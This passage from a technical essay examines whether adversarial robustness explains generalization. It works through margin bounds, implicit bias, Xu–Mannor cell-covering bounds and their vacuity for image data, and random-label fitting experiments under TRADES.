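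Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Williamson and Anthony solved this in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998) by letting the nested classes depend on the sample. Proofs of VC bounds compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size and count the labellings that the class can produce on both together. For the proof to work, a large margin on the training sample only has to make it very likely that this number is small. The bound can therefore use the measured margin, though with larger constants and extra logarithmic factors.

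Burges judged the resulting bounds much looser than the already very loose VC bounds. He trained support vector machines on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 60,000. The VC bound, computed from the ratio of radius to margin, was about 100 times the measured test error, which made it useless as an estimate, but the ratio was fairly good for ranking classifiers. The bound and the test error were both lowest at the same width of the Gaussian kernel. In further experiments on the digits 2 to 9, the kernel setting that minimized the bound was within a factor of two of the best one.

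A theorem of Vapnik, quoted by Burges, comes closer to a usable number. For the maximum-margin plane through the origin, the expected test error is at most the expected value of R²/γ² divided by the number of training examples. If that expected value is 100 and there are 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.2%. The theorem avoids the problem of the unknown margin by averaging over all possible training sets, so a margin measured on one training set cannot simply replace the average. The theorem also concerns the plane with the largest margin, whereas adversarial training requires only a margin of at least ε.

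### Which separator training finds

Many linear classifiers may correctly classify every point in the ε-ball around each training example, and the training algorithm determines which of them is learned. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others even though no term in the loss favours them.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows the effect of ε on a dataset of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, using a classifier with no constant b. Ordinary training by gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, w = (2, 1). If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1/4, they can reduce the first point's second coordinate to 0, so a positive second weight no longer helps there. The best direction becomes w = (1, 0), and the classifier no longer uses the second input.

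Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, with any constant step size, converges to this robust maximum-margin direction for every dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly. Earlier proofs needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension. But convergence is extremely slow. On the two-point dataset, the distance to the limit after t steps is close to ln ln t / ln t, or about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also show that for any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still far from its minimum after that many steps. Theorems about the limit may therefore describe real training runs poorly.

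The limit depends on the algorithm. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied steepest descent, a family of algorithms that measure step size in a chosen norm. They proved that, for very small steps, each algorithm approaches the robust separator whose weights are smallest in that norm. Equivalently, this separator minimizes a weighted sum of that norm and the dual of the perturbation norm, among all classifiers that separate the unperturbed data with an output margin of at least 1. The coefficient of the dual norm grows with ε.

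Gradient descent tends to find weights with a small ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, tends to find weights with a small ℓ1 norm. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Rademacher bounds on the robust loss contain a term that can grow with dimension under an ℓ2 constraint but not under an ℓ1 constraint. Tsilivis and colleagues compared the two algorithms on synthetic data labelled by a linear rule, with ε small enough for some linear classifier to be robust at every training example. When the rule and the inputs both had mostly nonzero entries, the algorithms generalized about equally well without perturbations. With perturbations and few training examples, their robust gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points.

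This result poses a problem for the simple form of the argument. The two algorithms used the same ε, data and hypothesis class, so the margin requirement ruled out the same functions for both. They differed in which of the remaining functions they chose. This difference disappears at the largest ε that the data allow, because all the maximum-margin separators then coincide. When the rule is dense and the inputs are sparse, the bounds favour ℓ2 instead of ℓ1, even under ℓ∞ attack.

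Changing how a classifier's weights are parameterized can have the same effect as changing the training algorithm. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight by a difference of two squares, u² − v², which leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged. Gradient descent on u and v then favours a small ℓ1 norm. In neural networks, it is harder to predict which norm training favours. With one hidden layer and ε = 0.2, a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients beat ordinary gradient descent by 4.1 points of robust accuracy at telling twos from sevens, but in convolutional networks ordinary gradient descent did better.

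In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024), Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues added an explicit penalty on the weights and calculated the exact test error for Gaussian inputs when the dimension and the number of examples are both very large. Under ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ1 penalty beat an ℓ2 penalty when data were scarce and ε was large. As ε grew, the best penalty moved smoothly from ℓ2 to ℓ1 through the intermediate norms.

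### Small radii still fit the noise

Linear regression shows most clearly what a small ε leaves free. Here the model predicts a number, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error on one example is

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖∗)²

where β holds the weights. With ℓ∞ perturbations the solutions closely resemble those of the Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error, and with ℓ2 perturbations they resemble ridge regression, which adds a squared ℓ2 penalty. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's.

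The exception occurs when there are more weights than examples, as in most neural networks. Many choices of β then fit the training data exactly, noise included. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that for every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The Lasso and ridge regression approach such a fit only as their penalty goes to zero.

A single example shows why the change is abrupt. Let y = 1, let x have ℓ2 length 1, and let the prediction be α. The objective is |1 − α| + ε|α|. As α increases from 0 to 1, the error falls at rate 1 and the penalty grows at rate ε. If ε is below 1, the minimum is therefore at α = 1, which fits the example perfectly, and if ε is above 1, it is at α = 0.

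Below the threshold, adversarial training leaves the model just as able to fit random labels, and any benefit comes from choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm. Above a second, larger threshold, all the weights are zero. The useful regularization happens between the two, where adversarial training has a practical advantage over the Lasso. To get a comparable guarantee on prediction error, the Lasso's penalty has to be set in proportion to the noise level, which is usually unknown. A suitable ε for ℓ∞ adversarial training depends on the size and number of the input features and on the number of examples, but not on the noise level.

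*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extended this to nonlinear functions by perturbing the features that a kernel computes instead of the input. The worst-case error then has the same form, with the norm of the function in place of ‖β‖∗. Training with a default radius often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The exact worst-case loss over a ball in input space is generally intractable for such functions, but the formula gives an upper bound on it if the radius in feature space is large enough to cover the input perturbations.

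## Generalization bounds that divide input space into small cells

The bounds for linear classifiers depend on how freely a class of functions can fit labels. Xu and Mannor use margins to bound the generalization gap without measuring any class of functions, so their argument also covers deep networks. They divide the space of examples into small cells and assume that a classifier's loss hardly changes within any cell that contains a training example. Its training error can then differ much from its error on fresh examples only if training and fresh examples fall into the cells in different proportions.

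### Algorithmic robustness

Suppose we divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells before drawing the training data. A learning algorithm has algorithmic robustness with K cells and loss variation τ if the trained classifier's losses on a training example and any other example in the same cell always differ by at most τ. ε-robustness instead constrains the classifier's labels, in balls centred on the inputs rather than in fixed cells.

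In their main example, Xu and Mannor consider a two-label classifier with an input-space margin of at least γ at every training example. They cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, trim the balls so that they do not overlap, and split each one by true label. This gives K = 2N cells, where N is the covering number of the input space at radius γ/2. A new example in the same cell as a training example has the same true label and is at most γ away, so the classifier gives both the same prediction and is right on both or wrong on both. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, τ is therefore zero.

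The cells have radius γ/2 because they are fixed before the data are drawn. A training example may therefore lie at the edge of its cell, and its margin must still reach the opposite edge. With ten classes instead of two, K is 10N.

A margin makes τ zero only for the error rate, because a loss that depends on the scores can vary within a cell even when the label does not. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c, it can vary by up to cγ within a cell of diameter γ. Smaller cells reduce this variation but increase the number of cells, K.

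### The theorem and its proof

Let a be the largest value the loss can take. Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

|test risk − training risk| ≤ τ + a √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The proof has four steps:

1. Write the test risk as a sum over cells, in which each term is the probability of the cell times the average loss in it.
2. Replace each cell's probability with the share of training examples that fall in it. An average loss is at most a, so the sum changes by at most aD, where D adds up the differences between share and probability over all cells.
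3. Compare the new sum with the training risk. Each training example's loss is within τ of every other loss in its cell, and so within τ of the cell's average. The two sums therefore differ by at most τ.
4. Bound D. It equals twice the largest amount by which the training share of any collection of cells exceeds the collection's probability. There are 2^K collections, and for each one the probability of an excess of λ/2 or more is at most exp(−nλ²/2). So D reaches λ with probability at most 2^K exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem.

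Only the last step is probabilistic. It compares the share of examples in each cell with the cell's probability, and it does not involve the classifier. Once the shares are close to the probabilities, the inequality holds simultaneously for every classifier and every bounded loss, so it also holds for a classifier trained on the same examples.

The margin affects the bound only through the size of the cells. A larger margin allows larger cells, which reduces the number of cells K and tightens the bound. This argument rigorously links robustness to generalization without assuming that robustness lowers the effective complexity of the hypothesis class.

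The theorem also has a version for classifiers that satisfy the condition at only some training examples. This version increases the bound by at most a for each of the other examples, averaged over the training set. After the ℓ2 adversarial training that Ding and colleagues measured, 37.8% of the training images had a margin below 0.05, so with cells matched to that margin, the increase in the bound on the error rate could be as large as 0.378.

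Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalization. This result gives less support to adversarial robustness than it seems to, because the weaker form does not refer to distances between inputs. That form requires only that the average loss on almost any fresh sample approaches the training loss as the sample grows, which is close to a definition of generalization.

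### What the bound gives in low dimensions

Suppose the inputs fill the cube [0,1]^d, there are two classes, and the classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.1 at all 50,000 training examples. Ten cells of width 0.1 fit along each side of the cube, so K is 2 × 10^d. With δ = 0.05, the theorem gives these limits on the gap between test and training error:

| Dimension d | Cells K | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
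| 1 | 20 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2.4 |

The bound is a useful guarantee in one dimension, but from five dimensions on it exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. With 50,000 examples, the bound is below 1 only if K is below about 36,000, and it is 0.1 or lower only if K is about 360 or less. For d = 5, a bound of 0.1 would require about 28 million examples.

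The bound is no better for losses with nonzero variation. Choosing γ to balance cγ against the square-root term gives a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 32,768 times as many for d = 13.

### What the bound gives for images

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a margin of 8/255 requires 32 cells along each side of the cube. With ten classes, K is about 10^4625. But the cells need to cover only the inputs that can occur, and photographs occupy a small part of the cube.

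Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many variables it takes to describe the images in a dataset, a number known as the intrinsic dimension. They estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, using the fact that on a d-dimensional surface the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows like r^d. To check the method, they generated dog images with at most ten free variables, and the estimates were around ten. For CIFAR-10 the estimates ranged from 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours they used.

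With the lower estimate of 13 dimensions, if CIFAR-10 images fill a cube of side 1, there are 32^13 cells per class and about 3.7 × 10^20 in all. The theorem's bound on the generalization gap is then about 100 million. At 26 dimensions, the bound is about 6 × 10^17. Getting the 13-dimensional bound below 1 would take more than 5 × 10^20 training images.

The side length of 1 is a guess, since nobody knows how far the images extend along their 13 directions. A smaller side would give fewer cells, but the bound drops below 1 only if the side is less than 1.9 cell widths. Images of the same class would then vary by no more than about 15 of the 255 brightness levels in each direction, and a change in lighting alone can cause more variation than that.

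A larger margin does not help either. A margin of 0.5 gives two cells per direction and 81,920 in total, and the bound is still 1.5. No classifier can even have this margin on images of two different classes, because every image is within 0.5 of the same uniform grey image.

Handwritten digits are the most favourable case. Pope and colleagues estimate that MNIST has between 7 and 13 intrinsic dimensions, and networks can be robust there at much larger radii. With a margin of 0.25 and 60,000 training images, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.9 for 7 dimensions and about 125 for 13. These dimension estimates are uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates from eight methods, ranging from about 8 to 85, for images of the digit 1 alone.

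Intrinsic dimension seems to affect learning in the direction the theorem suggests. Pope and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with 16 to 128 free variables. Networks needed more images to reach a given test error when there were more variables, while changing the number of pixels had little effect. But the effect seems to be much smaller than the theorem suggests. The best CIFAR-10 classifier they list was 99.4% accurate on test images and was trained on far fewer than 10^20 images.

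### The theorem of Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues applied the same theorem to neural networks. They use the ramp loss, which is 1 if the output margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. (Here γ is a threshold for scores, not a distance.) Their assumptions are:

- The network has ReLU and max-pooling units and no constant terms.
- The possible inputs form a k-dimensional surface that (C/ε)^k balls of radius ε can cover, where C depends on the data.
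- The network is ε-robust at every possible input.
- Along the straight line from an input to the nearest boundary point, the output margin falls steadily.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in ramp loss is then at most

max(0, 1 − u/γ) + √((2 ln 2 · (C/ε)^k + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where u = (smallest ‖w_i − w_j‖₂) × (product of the σ_min of the hidden layers) × v. The vectors w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights of two different classes, σ_min is a weight matrix's smallest singular value, and v is the smallest instance-space margin in the covering balls that contain training examples.

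The cells are the covering balls. Wen and colleagues consider two cases, since a robust network assigns a single label to each ball. If the training examples in a ball are misclassified, the ramp loss is 1 throughout the ball and does not vary. If they are correctly classified, every output margin in the ball is at least u, so every loss lies between 0 and max(0, 1 − u/γ), which is therefore the loss variation τ. The square root is the covering term from Xu and Mannor with K = (C/ε)^k.

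This argument doesn't cover the case where inputs in one ball have different true labels. Splitting each ball by label fixes this and multiplies K by the number of classes.

The theorem assumes that the network is robust at every possible input, so the label is constant on a ball of radius ε around any centre. If the network is robust only at the training examples, the balls need radius ε/2, as in Xu and Mannor's example, and K grows by a factor of 2^k, which is 8,192 for k = 13. Assuming robustness everywhere also limits the theorem to inputs that fall into separate pieces, as explained in the section on margins.

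The covering term is very relevant to the size of the bound, although Wen and colleagues call it "not very relevant" to their discussion and build their experiments on the quantities in u. The probability statement concerns only the cell counts, so the inequality holds for all values of γ at once, and we may choose γ after training. If u is positive, choosing γ = u makes the loss variation zero. This leaves only the covering term, which is extremely large for images.

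### Checking the step from distances to scores

The formula for u converts a distance in input space into an output margin. A small network shows that the conversion can fail.

Suppose a network has three inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU units, and two classes. The hidden layer's weight matrix is the identity, so all its singular values are 1. Class A has final weights (1, 10, 0) and class B has (0, 0, 1). The difference between these weight vectors is (1, 10, −1), which has length √102 ≈ 10.1.

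For the input x = (1, −5, 0.5), the ReLU units output (1, 0, 0.5), so class A scores 1, class B scores 0.5, and the output margin is 0.5. The nearest boundary point is (0.75, −5, 0.75), where both classes score 0.75. Its distance from x is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, and the output margin falls steadily on the way there, as the theorem assumes. According to the formula, the output margin at x should be at least 10.1 × 1 × 0.354 ≈ 3.57, but it is only 0.5.

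The error comes from the second hidden unit. Its input is −5, so its output is zero at x and all along the path to the boundary. The final weight of 10 on this unit has no effect on the scores, but it accounts for nearly all of the length 10.1. In their proof, Wen and colleagues delete the rows of the weight matrices that correspond to inactive units, but they then multiply by the full length of the final weight vector, including the entries for the deleted rows.

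If we change the second input from −5 to 5, all three units are active. The output margin is then 1 + 50 − 0.5 = 50.5, the distance to the boundary is 5.00, and the formula gives 10.1 × 5.00 = 50.5, which matches the margin exactly. More generally, the step holds if every hidden unit is active along the whole path to the nearest boundary point and no layer has more units than the layer before it. If a layer is wider than the one before it, the final weights can point in a direction that the layer never produces, and the smallest singular value does not reflect this. Neither condition is typical of ReLU networks, which are nonlinear only because some units are inactive on some inputs.

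The part of the proof that bounds the loss variation by output margins does not use this step. The theorem still holds if u is defined as the smallest output margin in the balls that contain training examples, but then it no longer connects the output margin to ε through the singular values. Even where the formula holds, it is weak for deep networks. In a plain network with 55 hidden layers whose smallest singular values are all 0.5, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

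Wen and colleagues treat the theorem as a guide to which quantities to measure. They acknowledge that it may be loose, since smaller output margins went with a smaller gap in loss in their experiments.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor named the dependence on K as a weakness of their approach and left its reduction as an open problem. In the worst case nothing can be done, because there are distributions for which the discrepancy D really does grow like √K. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got around this by letting the bound depend on the sample. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and let L = ln(2K/δ). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

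test risk − training risk ≤ τ + a (2.41 √(TL/n) + 2TL/n)

So T replaces K, which now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof must bound the total probability of the empty cells without adding up an error for each one. Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that this probability is 1 minus the probability of the occupied cells. The occupied cells contain all the training examples, so their share of the training set is 1. If their probability is not much lower than that, the empty cells have little total probability.

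The gain is large when most examples fall into a few cells. If the cell probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, decay exponentially, T grows only as a power of ln n, however large K is. This can happen when the data vary widely in a few directions and are almost constant in the others.

For images, Kawaguchi and colleagues divided the pixel cube into cells of width 0.1 and found that T was vastly smaller than K on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and five other datasets. This was inevitable because T cannot exceed n, while K for CIFAR-10 is 10^3072. The bound depends on how T compares with n, and the formula is below 1 only if TL is less than about 0.106n.

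For the CIFAR-10 cells, L is about 7,077. If each of the 50,000 images has a cell to itself, the bound is about 14,000. Even if all of them shared a single cell, it would be 1.19. The logarithm of K is proportional to the dimension, and in 3,072 dimensions it is already too large for the bound to be useful.

The smaller count of cells for 13-dimensional images reduces L to about 51. The bound is then below 1 only if the 50,000 images occupy at most 104 cells, an average of about 480 images per cell. But images in the same cell can differ by at most 8 brightness levels in any value. Apart from near-duplicates, photographs of different scenes differ by much more than this in at least one value, so almost every image has its own cell.

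The improvement therefore disappears in this situation, and no sharper inequality could restore it. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of the empty cells is roughly the number of cells with exactly one example, divided by n. If nearly every training image is alone in its cell, a new image almost always falls in an empty cell, where robustness at the training examples does not restrict the loss. For example, if training images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give the correct label throughout the ε-ball around each training image and a wrong label everywhere else. It has zero training error and is robust at every training example, but it gets almost every new image wrong.

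Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried larger cells. They projected each image to three weighted averages of its pixel values and put images with similar averages in the same cell. About 60,000 images then occupied fewer than 30 of the 100 cells. The older theorem is better here, since with 29 occupied cells and δ = 0.05 the covering part is 0.05 in the old bound and 0.16 in the new one. The covering part would be smaller in the new bound only if the images occupied at most two cells.

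Neither figure includes the loss variation, which Kawaguchi and colleagues do not report because it is the same in both bounds. Images with similar average brightness can show very different things, so a robust classifier may be right on one image and wrong on another in the same cell. The variation in error is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. Cells small enough to fit inside an ε-ball are almost all empty, and cells large enough to hold many images are much wider than the ball.

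### Average variation instead of the worst case

*Gentle Local Robustness Implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2025) starts from this problem with the loss variation. If two classes overlap, a cell can contain inputs of both, and then even the best possible classifier is right on some examples in the cell and wrong on others. The loss within that cell can therefore differ by as much as 1, so the older bounds exceed 1 however many examples there are. The paper uses the typical difference in loss within a cell instead of the largest. A few errors in a large cell then add little to the bound, which converges to the true error of the best classifier as the sample grows.

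*Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (2024) first circulated as a preprint. In its experiments on a large class of networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs, two of its bounds were often non-vacuous.

Even so, this finding is weak evidence that adversarial robustness narrows the gap, because a margin of ε does not control the average variation in cells much wider than the ε-ball. One has to estimate that variation from images outside the training set, and the same images can be used to bound the true error more directly. If a network was chosen without using them, its error rate on 50,000 such images is within about 0.6 percentage points of its true error with 95% probability.

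*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2026) describes most robustness-based bounds as vacuous in practical settings and proposes another refinement, based on local robustness and stability.

### A bound with no robustness condition

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) drops the robustness condition. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends only on the number of training examples in each cell. It holds without assumptions about the network or how it was trained. Than and Phan computed it for 30 ImageNet networks, using 200 cells and a stated confidence of 95%. One 50-layer network had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%. Its bound was 49.8% with randomly placed cells and 39.6% with cells built from ImageNet's validation images, which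 are separate from the training set.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated. With randomly placed cells, the added term does not depend on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. A classifier that stores the training images with their labels and mislabels every other image has zero training error. The theorem therefore limits its test error to 36.65%, but its actual test error is close to 100%.

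The mistake probably comes from a step that Than and Phan present as the key novelty of their proof. They fix the trained network, treat the training examples as random draws, and average over networks afterwards. But training chose the network to fit those examples, so the examples are no longer ordinary random draws once the network is fixed. Xu and Mannor's proof avoids this problem because its only random quantity is the number of examples in each cell, but this requires the condition on the loss within cells.

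All 30 well-trained networks have test errors below their computed bounds, but this doesn't guarantee that another network would. The bound also ranks networks by training error alone. The network with the lowest bound for randomly placed cells, 40.1%, has a test error of 20.3%, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8%, has a bound of 42.2%.

Than and Phan report a second quantity, a weighted sum of a network's errors in the 200 cells, which has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They computed those errors on the ImageNet validation images, which are also the usual source of published test errors. A high correlation is therefore expected and does not show that the quantity predicts generalization from training data.

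## Does the constraint shrink the set of functions a network can fit?

Premise 2 is that keeping the decision boundary out of the ε-balls lowers effective complexity. For flexible classifiers, whether this constraint shrinks "the class" depends on which of three sets of functions the term refers to.

Wen and colleagues drew the constrained set, which contains the hypotheses that give a single label to the whole ε-ball around each training example. This set is a subset of the hypothesis class, so the constraint can never make the class richer.

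The robust loss class contains, for every hypothesis, the function that gives its worst loss over the perturbation ball around each input, so the constraint does not shrink the class. Even a hypothesis whose decision boundary cuts through every ball contributes a function, though its loss is high. Bounds on the robust generalization gap depend on the complexity of this class, which can be higher than that of the ordinary loss class.

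The reachable functions are those that a training algorithm can find from its starting weights within the training time. There can be far fewer of them than the constrained set contains, and two algorithms with the same ε can reach different ones.

### Any labels fit if the balls do not touch

Suppose n training inputs are all more than 2ε apart and have arbitrary labels. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training input then assigns the label of xᵢ to the whole ε-ball around each training input xᵢ. This is because a point in that ball is at most ε from xᵢ and must be more than ε from any other training input xⱼ, since otherwise xᵢ and xⱼ would be at most 2ε apart.

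Every labelling of these inputs satisfies the constraint. If the hypothesis class contains all two-label classifiers, the Rademacher complexity of the constrained set on this sample is 1, the same as without the constraint.

The constraint has an effect only where the ε-balls around inputs meet, because two inputs at most 2ε apart must share a label. If we link every such pair and the n inputs fall into g linked groups, each group needs a single label, which can be chosen independently of the others. The number of two-label labellings therefore drops from 2ⁿ to 2^g.

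The size of the largest sample that can still be labelled in every possible way is therefore the packing number, the largest number of inputs that fit in the input space with every two more than 2ε apart. For ℓ∞ balls with ε = 8/255, each colour value can take 16 levels (0, 17, 34, ..., 255), so the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images has a packing number of 16^3072, or about 10^3699. The packing number is still about 4.5 × 10^15 in a cube of side 1 with 13 dimensions, the low estimate of the images' intrinsic dimension. It would be below 50,000, the number of training images, and so force some of them to share labels, only in three dimensions or fewer.

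### Why a linear classifier loses more

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, discuss the largest number of points whose entire ε-balls a class can label in every possible way, a measure that applies to both linear and flexible classifiers. This number never exceeds the VC dimension. For the class of all functions it equals the packing number, and for linear classifiers with ℓ2 balls it equals the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of complexity at a given margin.

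For planes through the origin, this measure is at most R²/γ², the ratio in the linear VC bound. To prove this, suppose n points lie within distance R of the origin, and for every choice of labels yᵢ = ±1 some weight vector w of length 1 classifies them all with margin γ. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for each point. Adding these inequalities gives w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≥ nγ, so the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ has length at least nγ whatever the labels are. If we choose the labels by fair coin tosses, the average squared length of that vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ, which is at most nR². So n²γ² ≤ nR², which gives n ≤ R²/γ².

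The proof adds up the inequalities for all the points, which works because they all use the same vector w. A flexible classifier can orient its boundary differently around each point, so the inequalities can't be combined this way. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, linear classifiers can label at most 100 balls freely, whatever the dimension d. The class of all functions can label at least 5^d balls freely, which is about 10^2147 when d = 3,072.

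A network of fixed size lies somewhere between the two. It may be too small to fit every labelling that the geometry permits, and the number of weights needed for a robust fit is a separate question. But if the network is large enough, the margin alone removes very little.

### How far apart real images are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) tests whether the balls touch by searching four image datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1.

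| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances between images of different classes exceed 2ε, apart from a few exceptions in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In SVHN, three of the 73,257 training images had to be removed, two of them copies of one picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet needed a similarly small number of exceptions. On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in some colour value, and a difference of 17 would be enough to exceed 2ε.

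Yang and colleagues use this separation to argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. They prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a classifier that is correct throughout the ball of radius r around every possible example. The same measurement weakens the regularization argument, because a sufficiently flexible model can robustly fit every training label at the usual ε, including those of awkward or mislabelled examples, apart from the few exceptions.

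The table covers only pairs with different labels. Two nearly identical photographs of the same car cause no conflict under their true labels, but if each is randomly assigned one of ten labels, those labels will differ nine times out of ten. Determining how well a constrained network can fit arbitrary labels therefore requires either the distances between all pairs or an experiment.

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones argue in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that the distance between images overstates the largest sensible ε. For each training image, they took the 3,072 nearest images of another class and found the weighted average of them that was closest to the training image. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance is 0.578 in the ℓ2 norm, whereas half the distance between the closest two images of different classes is 1.375.

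If an image's ball reaches such a blend, no plane can separate the ball from the neighbours, so a robust boundary has to bend around the ball. If the blend no longer shows the original object, the constraint also imposes a wrong label. Most of the blends Kienitz and colleagues inspected were blurred and showed no recognizable object, so they treat 0.578 as the largest usable radius.

That number limits which labels make sense, but it doesn't limit which labels a classifier can fit, since the nearest-neighbour classifier still gives every training image's ball its correct label at any radius below 1.375. The number is a minimum over the dataset, and few images come near it. Of 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 image with another class, only 132 had a blend closer than 1.375. For SVHN the paper gives two different values, 0.255 and 0.525. The result doesn't translate easily to ℓ∞ balls. As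 the paper points out, changing 340 pixels by 8/255 moves an image further than 0.578, but an ℓ∞ ball contains the blend only if no single value has to change by more than ε.

Kienitz and colleagues used the 132 blends to compare thirteen published robust networks with copies they retrained in the ordinary way. In the four pairs they report in detail, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the blends the label of the original image, while the retrained copies did so for 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. The sample is small and covers unusual points, but the result agrees with the drawing by Mądry and colleagues, in which a boundary that avoids the balls has to wind, so the constraint can rule out simple functions as well as complicated ones.

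### Fitting random labels under attack

If the constraint substantially lowered effective complexity, a network trained under it should struggle to fit labels unrelated to the images. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes and trained a wide 28-layer network against a 10-step attack with ε = 8/255.

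They compared standard adversarial training with TRADES, which minimizes the loss on the unaltered images plus a penalty on how much the predicted probabilities change within the ball. They gave the penalty a weight of 6. With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. With random labels, standard adversarial training failed to converge, but TRADES fitted nearly all of them.

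| Labels (all with TRADES) | Extra regularizers | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | none | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| True | image augmentation, weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | image augmentation, weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

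The first two rows are the strongest evidence against premise 2 for large networks. Both use the same architecture, method and ε, and reach practically identical robust training accuracy. Yet one network predicts new images fairly well, while the other, trained on random labels, does no better than guessing. A complexity measure that depends only on the architecture and the constraint has the same value for both, so any valid bound built on it must be loose enough to cover the random-label network's 90-point drop in clean accuracy from training to test data.

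The last two rows complicate this a little. Dong and colleagues conclude that the usual regularizers do not significantly affect the ability to memorize, but augmentation (random cropping and flipping) together with weight decay cut robust training accuracy by 30 points on random labels and by only 2 on true labels. The ε-ball constraint is present in all four rows, so it alone cannot explain this difference.

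The robust accuracies in the table come from the 10-step attack. With true labels, switching to AutoAttack lowered TRADES's robust accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 test images and 19 on SVHN. A drop of that size would still leave most of the random labels fitted.

The result was similar on CIFAR-100, for two other network designs and for ℓ2 balls of radius 1, though TRADES stopped short of 100% on SVHN. TRADES also fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with true labels. Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable gradients, but some images of different classes are also too close together. Robustness at 32/255 requires them to be more than 64 brightness levels apart, and the closest two measured on CIFAR-10 are only 54 apart. Some training images must therefore fail, although the minimum distance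 does not show how many.

### Why standard adversarial training failed on random labels

Dong and colleagues trace standard adversarial training's failure to fit random labels to the path that training takes, though the failure could be read as a regularizing effect because the method did fit true labels. A small change in the weights can move the worst point in a ball far from where it was, so the gradient of the worst-case loss changes abruptly. They prove that, between two settings of the weights, this gradient can change by as much as the clean gradient does plus 2εK, where K measures how quickly the clean gradient changes with the input. They also compared gradients for the same data from one pass to the next and found that their directions were less similar under standard adversarial training than under TRADES.

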